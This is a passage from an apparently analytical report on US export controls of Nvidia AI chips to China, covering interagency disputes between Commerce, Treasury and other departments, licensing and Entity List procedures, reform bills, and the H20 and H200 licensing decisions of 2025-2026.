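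Officials rarely say how much they value an extra month of lead over China. Bessent came close in September when he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). Taken literally, this implies a value so high that almost any control would be justified, however large the retaliation. There is good reason not to take it literally, because it would also make the other estimates nearly irrelevant.

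The sum leaves out timing. A control might delay China's progress by six months in 2027 and still speed it up by 2030, because Chinese chipmakers respond to the control. Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much this could matter.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

In December 2026, Rhodium Group compared two policies. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American AI compute, but only through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the US government blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

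The figures below are the AI compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in every column. But opponents of controls think the policy itself affects how quickly Chinese production grows. In the most extreme version of their view, strict enforcement causes the fast growth and trade prevents it. If so, strict enforcement with fast growth should be compared with the transactional policy with slow growth. Both give 5x, so the controls would have gained nothing by 2030.

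Even then, strict enforcement gives a much larger lead in 2027. An official who expects full recursive self-improvement around that year should therefore prefer strict enforcement, even if they accept everything Huang says about Huawei. If the effects of AI arrive gradually over the 2030s, a temporary lead in 2027 is worth much less. These leads are ratios of chips, however, and the gap between American and Chinese models has so far been much smaller than the gap in compute.

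Rhodium Group thinks neither scenario is the most likely outcome. It expects fear of retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House to keep the United States from committing to either policy, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance.

It also concludes that both policies require Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated renting. A Chinese company that can get chips through a shell company in Singapore doesn't depend on a licensed American supplier, so officials who want to sell to China also have a reason to act against companies that divert chips. Fear of retaliation is the only one of Huang's premises that supports leaving such companies alone, so Commerce's reluctance to blacklist Megaspeed needs further explanation.

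### Whether departments explain the positions

In a 1969 article and his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that government policy comes from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests, rather than being chosen the way a single person would choose it. In this bureaucratic politics model, the result may be something none of the officials wanted. Each official's power depends partly on the formal route a decision has to take, which Allison called an action channel. Bessent was describing an action channel when he complained that "Commerce has the pen".

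Miles's law is that "where you stand depends on where you sit." Rufus Miles, an American budget official, came up with it in the late 1940s, when a budget examiner who had criticised an agency took a job there and soon began defending its spending.

Lutnick's change of tone resembles the examiner's. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he said that Chinese developers should stop using American tools to compete with the United States, and promised to be tough. He later ran the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote American business, and became the main opponent of new controls. But the department had the same mission in 2022, when it wrote the original chip controls.

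Of the five departments that Bessent discussed, only Defense and Commerce took the side that their missions suggest. State and the Trade Representative have to deal with Beijing, so Miles's law implies that they, like Treasury, would be cautious. Miles's law has also done poorly in more systematic tests. Edward Rhodes found in 1994 that the US Navy's spending on aircraft, submarines and surface ships didn't depend on which of those branches its chief had come from.

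Bessent's job is unusually broad for a Treasury secretary. In June he called himself one of the key people responsible for AI policy and the lead official on economic relations with China, Guancha reported. This makes his position more surprising, since a lead negotiator has a lot to lose from angering the other side. He may see the controls as leverage in the talks. He said in the same speech that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. In November he promoted a dialogue with China on AI risks, including a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

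Bessent's views may also be sincere. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In July he threatened sanctions against Chinese developers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He did both months before the Megaspeed scandal gave him an opportunity to embarrass Lutnick. But in November he said that H200 sales needed no further restriction, which suggests that keeping China from getting ahead is not his only concern.

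### Rivalry, access and the president's trade aims

Waldvogel and colleagues reported that Bessent and Lutnick have competed for influence over economic policy since they both sought the Treasury job. This rivalry helps explain why Bessent attacked Commerce on television, but not why Hegseth, Rubio and Greer took his side. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) called the attack an unusually public rebuke.

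Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that Commerce has also competed with the White House science office for control of AI policy, though a White House spokesperson called that account "fake news". A department defending its authority may resist orders from others, whatever those orders require.

Industry access could explain part of Lutnick's position. Before he joined the government, he ran Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment bank that held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock at the time, and he developed a warm relationship with Huang, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Took Softer Line On Nvidia* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that others in the administration and Congress accused Commerce of being too cozy with Nvidia. This doesn't prove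 that the stock or the friendship changed a decision. Access probably matters more because officials often hear the company's arguments, and Nvidia's had a good deal of success. In March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company suggested giving China leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Within months, the administration had allowed H20 sales to resume, over the protests of security experts and officials from Trump's first term.

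Trump's aims explain more of the record than any of these factors. He wanted a good relationship with Xi Jinping, whom he was due to meet in November for the third time that year. Lutnick's warnings of a trade war fit that goal, so he may have been following the president's priorities as much as his department's. Trump also remained sympathetic to Huang. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Trump posted during the hearing that Huang should be free to carry on with his work if investigators found nothing important.

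The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a similar point against Allison in 1972, arguing that presidents choose their officials and can overrule them, so blaming the bureaucracy lets a president avoid responsibility. According to the officials, Trump twice approved action against diversion before November but did not force Commerce to carry it out. Commerce published the rule on rented chips only after the scandal over Huang had made inaction politically damaging. That day, Trump told reporters of the two views among his advisers, "You can't say either is wrong or right."

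## How an assessment becomes a licence decision, a listing or a rule

An official who thinks a chip sale is dangerous can try to get the licence refused, the buyer added to the Entity List, or Commerce's rules changed. Other departments can outvote Commerce on licences and listings, but they have no vote on rules. Commerce runs all three procedures, and some of the deadlines start only when it acts, so it can control the timing even when it is outvoted.

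### Licence applications

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires other agencies to take part in licensing but leaves most of the details to the president. Those details come from an older executive order, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), which gave State, Defense and Energy the right to review any application and set a deadline for each step. (A fourth reviewer, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of State in 1999.) The current regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, repeats these steps and deadlines.

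Suppose an American server maker applies to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. Commerce, State and Energy are willing to approve the sale, but Defense believes that the company works for China's armed forces. If everyone takes all the time allowed, the case goes like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | BIS registers the application |
| 9 | BIS sends it to Defense, State and Energy |
| 39 | State and Energy recommend approval, Defense recommends denial |
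| 53 | The chair of the Operating Committee, a group of officials from the four departments, approves the sale |
| 58 | An assistant secretary of defense appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy |
| 69 | That committee, made up of assistant secretaries, votes 3–1 to approve |
| 74 | The Defense Secretary appeals to the Export Administration Review Board |
| 85 | The board, made up of the four cabinet secretaries, votes 3–1 to approve |
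| 90 | The Defense Secretary appeals to the president |

The steps total 90 days, which is the limit for settling an application or sending it to the president, who has no deadline.

On day 53, the chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, considers the other departments' recommendations and decides alone. The chair could have approved the sale even if Defense, State and Energy had all recommended denial. The three departments would have had the votes on the next committee to reverse that decision, but only if one of them had appealed within five days.

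The first appeal must come in writing from a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, and must cite the law and the regulation that support it. The next two require a letter from the head of the department. An analyst at Defense who is worried about a sale therefore has to persuade an assistant secretary to appeal and, for the later appeals, the Defense Secretary. The company can make its case more easily, because it can address the Operating Committee in person. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who may know the most about the buyer, attend the committee's meetings but can't vote.

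A department that doesn't respond within 30 days, or that objects without citing a legal basis, counts as having no objection. Neither the order nor the regulation sets a similar penalty for Commerce if it misses its own deadlines, and the order gives applicants no right to sue.

The review policy also matters because Defense needs a legal basis to refuse. A presumption of denial provides one in the regulation itself, but under case-by-case review, which now applies to H200s, Defense has to explain what is wrong with the particular sale.

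### How to slow down a licence

The 90-day process can take much longer than 90 days because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions and while officials check that the buyer is genuine or seek assurances from a foreign government. In the example, Defense has until day 19 to ask for missing information. If it asks who owns the cloud company and the applicant needs 40 days to find out, every later date moves by 40 days, and the case may not reach the president until day 130. Defense could be asking for a good reason or to delay the case.

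An exporter can't ship while its licence application is pending, so a slow review works like a temporary denial. But a company that the government hasn't yet listed can keep buying anything that doesn't already need a licence. Officials who want tighter controls can therefore gain from delaying a licence decision, while those who want looser controls can gain from delaying a listing.

In 2001 the General Accounting Office, Congress's watchdog (now the Government Accountability Office), found that consulting other agencies added significantly to the time licences took at both State and Commerce. State, which licenses weapons exports, handled two thirds of its applications without consulting other agencies, and these took an average of 23 days in fiscal year 2000.

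The watchdog found the opposite problem a year later. Companies unsure which rules cover a product can ask Commerce to classify it, but Commerce rarely consulted State or Defense about these requests. It had wrongly put some items under its own rules when they belonged under State's stricter ones. If Commerce tells a company that it doesn't need a licence, the other departments have no application to review.

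Departments also depend on one another for records of past licences. Clinton's order requires them to share this information promptly, but only on request and case by case. A Defense official who wants to know how many chips a customer has already received may have to ask Commerce.

The 2018 Act lets the chairman or the senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee demand licensing information that Commerce otherwise keeps confidential. In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power to demand information about the enforcement of chip controls on China, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

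### Votes on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides by majority vote whether to list a company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Commerce chairs the committee, and its four regular members, Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, have one vote each. Treasury sometimes joins as a fifth member.

Bessent said that Treasury, Defense, State and the Trade Representative all wanted to list Megaspeed. That sounds like an overwhelming majority, but the Trade Representative has no seat and Treasury has one only sometimes:

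- **Without Treasury:** Defense and State have two votes out of four, which isn't a majority.
- **With Treasury:** the three departments have three votes out of five, which is.

If the committee ties or otherwise fails to reach a majority by the deadline, the case goes to the same two bodies that hear licence appeals, and then to the president. Treasury has no vote on either body, so if Commerce lost 3–2 on the committee and appealed, the next vote could be 2–2. Energy, which Bessent didn't mention, would then decide whether there was a majority.

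Removing a company from the list, or changing its entry, requires a unanimous vote, so Defense alone can block a removal that Commerce wants to offer Beijing in trade talks. But the appeal bodies decide by majority, even on removals, so three departments could overrule Defense there. Defense could still appeal to the president.

The committee also approves trusted foreign buyers, known as validated end-users, who can receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* reverses the voting rules for these buyers, requiring a unanimous vote to approve one and a majority vote to remove one. Both sets of rules make it easier to tighten controls than to loosen them.

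### What it means to have the pen

The voting rules favour restriction, but a listing requires a vote. Any member of the End-User Review Committee can propose a listing by sending it to the chair, who works for Commerce. The committee must vote within 30 days of the chair first circulating the proposal, unless all its members agree to postpone. But the rules set no deadline for the chair to circulate it, and departments can't appeal until the committee has voted.

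Commerce has a second chance to delay a change to the list after the committee votes. BIS drafts the change, and the rules set no deadline for publishing it, even though the committee's decision counts as every department's permission to publish.

Bessent was describing this power when he said that Commerce "has the pen". In Washington, the office with the pen drafts the document that others comment on. In export controls, Commerce also decides when the other agencies see a proposal and when a decision takes effect.

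Bessent said that the departments had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but once the chair has circulated a proposal, the case can reach the president within 67 days (30 for the vote and 37 for the appeals). Either the proposal was stuck at one of the points without a deadline, or the other departments agreed to wait or didn't use their right to appeal. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he also told CNBC "there was coordination". If that meant informal agreement among the departments rather than a recorded vote, the deadlines may never have started.

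### Rules and letters to single companies

Commerce has the most control over regulations. The End-User Review Committee can only recommend a change to the rules, such as a new performance limit for chips. Commerce normally writes the draft, and the White House budget office usually circulates it to the other departments. Those departments can object to a draft and delay it, but they can't make Commerce write one, so anyone who prefers the existing rule has an advantage.

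Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a new export control rule into force almost at once, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and collect public comments first.

Other parts of the government can also draft a rule, as Treasury and the National Security Council did for the November rule on rented chips. BIS still had to issue it because the legal authority belongs to Commerce.

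A faster tool is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or destination. BIS used such letters in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, about six weeks before it published the first chip controls. A letter can take effect as soon as the company receives it, but it binds only that company, so a competitor with a similar chip or a reseller with stock of the same one can keep selling until it gets a letter too.

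The End-User Review Committee can decide to send a letter instead of listing a company. Its chair, who comes from Commerce, then prepares the letter, and a deputy assistant secretary at Commerce signs it.

### Going to the president privately

A dissenting department that takes the formal route to the president must put its case in writing, cite the law and wait until the cabinet-level board has voted, so the president hears the objection after the other secretaries have considered it. A cabinet member who talks to the president directly can skip these safeguards, and the other secretaries may not find out what was said.

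Lutnick met Trump privately at least once to change the president's mind about limits on chip exports, according to an unnamed official quoted by Caputo and Curi. Their sources said that at the meeting on 5 November, Lutnick seemed to agree to act but added, "I need to check with the president." After Trump approved the measures that evening, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". Commerce didn't immediately comment on these allegations.

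Both remarks are normal for a cabinet secretary and would break no rule. They work as delaying tactics because a spoken decision by the president has no deadline. Someone, usually Commerce, still has to turn it into a listing, a letter or a regulation.

Lutnick's opponents also went straight to Trump, and nothing in the accounts suggests they filed a formal appeal. An informal decision was faster, but it left them no written ruling to hold Commerce to.

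Under Clinton's executive order, the head of any interested department can require the Commerce Secretary to bring a licensing question of national security or major policy to the cabinet-level board. Treasury Secretary Bessent could have used this shortcut to get a chip licence before the board, even though his department has no vote on licences. The order has no such shortcut for listings or new rules.

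### The AI task force

In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that it would be led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the force would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure.

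The task force has no formal role in export controls. The licensing order and the Entity List rules give it no seat, vote or right of appeal, and it can't issue a licence or a regulation. Clayton's position is similar, because the intelligence agencies advise on these decisions but don't vote. The Federal Trade Commission has no part in them.

It could still matter informally. Clayton had already pressed Commerce to act against diversion, according to Caputo and Curi's sources, and leading the president's task force gives him another reason to see Trump about AI. The drawback is that the official who oversees assessments of Chinese AI would also help make AI policy. Analysts who know what their director wants may find it harder to tell him that the evidence is weak.

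### Proposals to change the process

The simplest reform would be to set deadlines where there are none. In June 2026 Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a bill to speed up decisions on the Entity List (Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026)). A deadline would help most if it ran from the day a department submits a proposal and also covered publication. The main argument against faster decisions is that a listing can ruin a company, and if the evidence turns out to be wrong, getting off the list takes a unanimous vote or a successful appeal by one of the departments.

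Another option is to let the Operating Committee decide licences by majority vote. Clinton made this change in 1996 for certain satellites and jet engine technology, and a president could do the same for AI chips without going to Congress. A majority of departments would then no longer have to appeal to overrule the chair. Commerce could reply that departments can already appeal, and that letting the chair decide keeps routine applications moving. Limiting the change to advanced chips would avoid most of the delay to routine applications.

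*Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would reform how the bureau handles licences and create technical advisory committees. Outside experts could help officials judge whether a chip has good foreign substitutes, but many of the people who know advanced chips best work for companies that sell them.

Moving BIS out of Commerce would be a much bigger change. The Obama administration proposed in 2010 to combine licensing for weapons and dual-use goods in a single agency, but Congress never created one. Supporters of a move argue that a department whose job is to promote business shouldn't decide which sales are too dangerous. Critics of the current arrangement also point to trade talks. In a July 2025 letter to Commerce, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) objected to using export controls as leverage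 and quoted Lutnick's remark that the administration had put chips "in the trade deals with the magnets".

The argument against moving BIS out of Commerce is that Commerce understands the companies and products better. Defense might refuse harmless sales because it wouldn't have to answer for the lost business. Moving BIS also wouldn't stop a president from allowing chip sales in exchange for magnets. Commerce wrote the strict controls of 2022 and resisted new ones in 2026, so who runs the department and what the president wants may matter more than which department BIS belongs to.

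Some members of Congress want a say over individual chip sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced by Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, would give Congress 30 days to review licences for advanced chips going to China and a chance to block them, much as it reviews large arms sales. Supporters think the administration has failed to police itself. The Star (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at an April session on chip bills that the administration had "completely dropped the ball on export controls". Lutnick told senators that Trump had to balance the controls against his relationship with Xi Jinping, and that "the president understands it the best".

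A congressional veto would be weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn executive decisions by itself. It has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has never blocked an arms sale with such a resolution. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all of them. The review period might still be useful, because it would reveal planned sales and give opponents 30 days to press the White House.

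An outright ban in law would be stronger, and by December 2026 Congress was close to passing one. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act planned for the annual defence bill would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Senator Jim Banks had got the Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected that month to the addition of the Act and two other chip measures, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

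Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach all three measures to the annual defence bill. Five days later a senior House Republican released the bill's text, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures are more likely to pass as part of it than alone.

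A ban would decide in advance a question that the departments now dispute case by case, and neither a committee chair's delay nor a private talk with the president could undo it. It would also be hard to adjust, because Congress might have to pass another law before the 18 months were over if China offered a major concession in return for Blackwell chips, or if Huawei caught up and the ban no longer served its purpose.

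## Licences for Nvidia chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, citing a risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In December Trump agreed to let the company sell China the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high on the government's measure of speed. By then the trade talks had progressed and the White House had come to rate Huawei much more highly, but officials had not announced that the military danger had fallen.

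The table lists the main decisions. The B30A was a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, with about half the computing power of the B300.

| Date | Chip | TPP | Decision | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | Licence required | Letter to Nvidia |
| July 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | Licences promised | Existing licensing rules |
| August 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | 15% of revenue for the government | Informal agreement |
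| Autumn 2025 | B30A | About 30,000 | Sales refused | Existing presumption of denial |
| December 2025 | H200 | 15,832 | Sales allowed for a 25% cut | Social media post |
| January 2026 | H200 and similar | Under 21,000 | Case-by-case review, 25% tariff | BIS rule and presidential proclamation |

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia had designed the H20 so that it could be sold to China without a licence. On 9 April 2025, BIS sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. The 2023 limits did not cover those speeds. The H20 has a low TPP, but it exchanges data with its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. That speed helps a lot in running a finished model. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

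On 14 July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences after all. Huang had met Trump a few days earlier. David Sacks argued that H20 sales would keep Huawei from taking over the Chinese market, and Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Bessent, who was leading the trade talks with Beijing, called the ban "a negotiating chip". Two weeks later 20 security experts and former officials, including a deputy national security adviser from Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to restore the ban, citing the H20's strength at running models.

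Bessent's remark makes it hard to see the April decision as a security assessment. It is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's suggestion that the H20 wasn't worth worrying about, because a ban is useful in a negotiation only if the other side wants the product.

In August the White House agreed to grant the licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated a lower share. The deal had legal problems, because the 2018 export control law forbids the government to charge a fee for a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration never issued a regulation to put the deal into force. This made little difference, because China was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the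 quarter to October 2025, and 15% of that would have been about $7.5 million.

### Why Trump refused Blackwell and allowed the H200

Trump said in August 2025 that he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with 30–50% less processing power, and in October he planned to discuss Blackwell with Xi Jinping at their meeting in South Korea. The Wall Street Journal reported that Rubio, Greer and Lutnick advised against allowing the sales. After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi hadn't discussed Blackwell and that he would keep the most advanced chips for the United States. This required no new rule, because BIS already reviewed applications for such licences with a presumption of denial.

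This is the clearest case in which the argument for restriction won. Lutnick supported restriction here, so his resistance to new controls in 2026 doesn't mean that he wanted to sell China everything. Refusing to sell a chip that China has never been able to buy also gives Beijing less reason to retaliate than cutting off something it could already buy.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China, a compromise between the H20 and the B30A. The same day, the Justice Department announced a case against people accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China. Sacks supported the sales, and officials justified them with an estimate of Huawei's production that now looks far too high. The best-documented opposition came from Congress. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, warned that the sales could undercut a strategic advantage that Trump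 had won in his first term (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*).

### How the government takes its 25%

The administration used a tariff, rather than a licence fee, to collect money from H200 sales. Trump's January 2026 proclamation put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The proclamation relies on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president tax imports that threaten national security.

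TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for a Chinese buyer would normally not pass through the United States, but the January rule requires an American laboratory to test the chips. If Nvidia declares a value of $20,000 for an H200, it pays $5,000 in tariff when the chip arrives from Taiwan. A laboratory tests a sample from the shipment, and the chip then leaves for China. Nvidia can't avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, because BIS still presumes that it will deny licences for exports from abroad, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out.

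TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* explains that the administration chose this arrangement because it cannot legally charge export fees directly. BIS says the tests serve security by confirming that each chip matches its licence. An independent laboratory in Taiwan could also do that, so the tariff is probably the main reason for routing the chips through the United States. A court might still rule that the tariff is in effect an export tax.

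### The January 2026 conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an application case by case only if the exporter certifies that it meets all the conditions. Otherwise the presumption of denial applies. The conditions are:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
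- Exports won't delay any American customer's order for the company's advanced chips, and won't take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The total TPP of the product exported to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application.
- The chips aren't for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use. No military user or company on the Entity List takes part in the sale or gets remote access.
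- The Chinese buyer describes how it checks its own customers and how it protects the site.
- The exporter lists any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
- A buyer that rents out the chips won't pass on models trained on them to users whom the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States checks the performance of every shipment there, by sampling if it wishes. It may have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee.

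The performance limits are very close to the specifications of AMD's MI325X. That chip does about 2,615 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 20,920, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 is further below the limits, and the B30A exceeds them. BIS seems to have chosen the MI325X and H200 first and then set the limits to include them.

The volume limit is generous. If Nvidia had shipped 1.8 million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 900,000 to China. Because the limit counts all shipments since the launch, it stays high even after American customers move to newer chips. But it doesn't count the Blackwell chips those customers have bought, so the American lead in total compute would be much larger than two to one.

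BIS says in the rule that the extra conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This aim is weaker than that of the 2022 controls, which were meant to keep advanced chips away from China.

The Chinese buyer supplies much of the information that the exporter certifies. BIS promises to check relevant parts of it, but US officials can't easily see who is using a server in China. The condition on remote users is especially hard to enforce because a military research institute could rent computing time through a company that looks civilian.

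### Is an older chip safe to sell?

Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The administration defended H200 sales by pointing out that American customers were moving to Blackwell and would soon have its successor, Rubin. Critics instead compare the H200 with the chips China can make. The table uses the manufacturers' specifications for both comparisons.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | TPP relative to the H200 |
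|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3,200 | 0.76 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 60,000 | 8,000 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | At least 140,000 | 22,000 | At least 8.8 |

The H200 is well behind Nvidia's newest chips, though the table slightly overstates the gap. The B300 and Rubin scores depend on 4-bit calculations, which the H200 can't do natively. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about two and a half times as fast as the H200.

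But the H200 also beats both Huawei chips on speed and memory, and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold above which the 2023 rules require a licence regardless of chip size. Approving the H200 was therefore a much bigger step than approving the H20, which was slower than the 910C but had faster memory. Huawei's software problems make the H200's real advantage larger than the table shows.

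A buyer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them. On these figures, 100,000 H200s have the processing power of about 26,000 B300s at the B300's best setting, or 40,000 at 8 bits. The H200s need more electricity and space, but China has plenty of both. The House Select Committee on the CCP called total compute the most decisive factor in advanced AI and quoted the phrase that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints".

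How much a chip sale adds to what China could make or obtain anyway is a better measure of its safety than the chip's age. By that measure, 10,000 H200s would matter little, but a million would roughly double the compute that Chinese factories add in a year. The administration's volume limit addresses this only indirectly, because it depends on how many H200s Americans have bought, not on how many chips China has.

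Kessler defended the rule on different grounds, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is a version of the argument that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology. That strategy works best if China buys many chips, which conflicts with the rule's security conditions because they work best if it buys few.

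Both parties in Congress were sceptical of the rule. The day after BIS released it, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to China, the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that his committee voted 42–2 a week later for his bill to restrict such sales. Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said it would handicap Trump in dealing with China, according to ArcaMax.

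In April 2026, while Commerce was deciding how many H200s to license, the CIA, the National Security Agency, State and Energy gave Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee a classified briefing on the controls. The two chairmen said afterwards that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment had "strengthened America's advantage" (House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026)). The statement gives their opinion and doesn't say what the agencies told them, but it suggests that the briefing gave them no reason to change their minds.

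### How the departments reviewed the applications

Commerce began sending H200 applications to State, Defense and Energy in December 2025, before it published the new rule, according to Reuters' *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. An administration official promised that the review would not be "some perfunctory box we are checking", The American Bazaar reported.

The licence review took much longer than the 30 days the departments are allowed. By early February Commerce had finished its analysis, but State was holding up the licences for a security review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). Chinese customers were waiting to see the conditions before placing orders.

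The main dispute was over customer checks. The government had said in January that it would approve sales to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Nvidia wouldn't accept the draft requirement for ensuring that China's armed forces didn't use the chips (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions*, 2026). Nvidia described itself as an intermediary between the government and its customers, and warned that unworkable conditions would send buyers to foreign chipmakers, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia’s China H200 Exports Still Stalled as U.S. Presses Strict KYC Terms*. The company had a point, since it can't inspect everything a customer does with a chip after the sale, but that is also a reason to doubt that the conditions would work.

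Lutnick took State's side. At a hearing on 10 February, he said that Commerce had worked out the terms with State and that they were not negotiable (Lahiri, 2026, *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls*). State's concerns thus affected the terms and timing of the licences, though Trump had already decided to allow sales. The press accounts don't cover what Defense and Energy asked for.

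Commerce may have become less patient later, if Kessler pressed his staff for approvals as reported. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he did, and Stanciuc notes that two of them said Kessler had overruled other departments' objections. The licensing procedure allows this unless a department appeals, and no public account mentions an appeal over an H200 licence.

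### Which buyers Commerce approved

Mast's committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026, using a power in the 2018 Act to disclose confidential export data. House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called it the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history. The records cover applications up to 11 May:

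| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 |
| Total | 879,868 |

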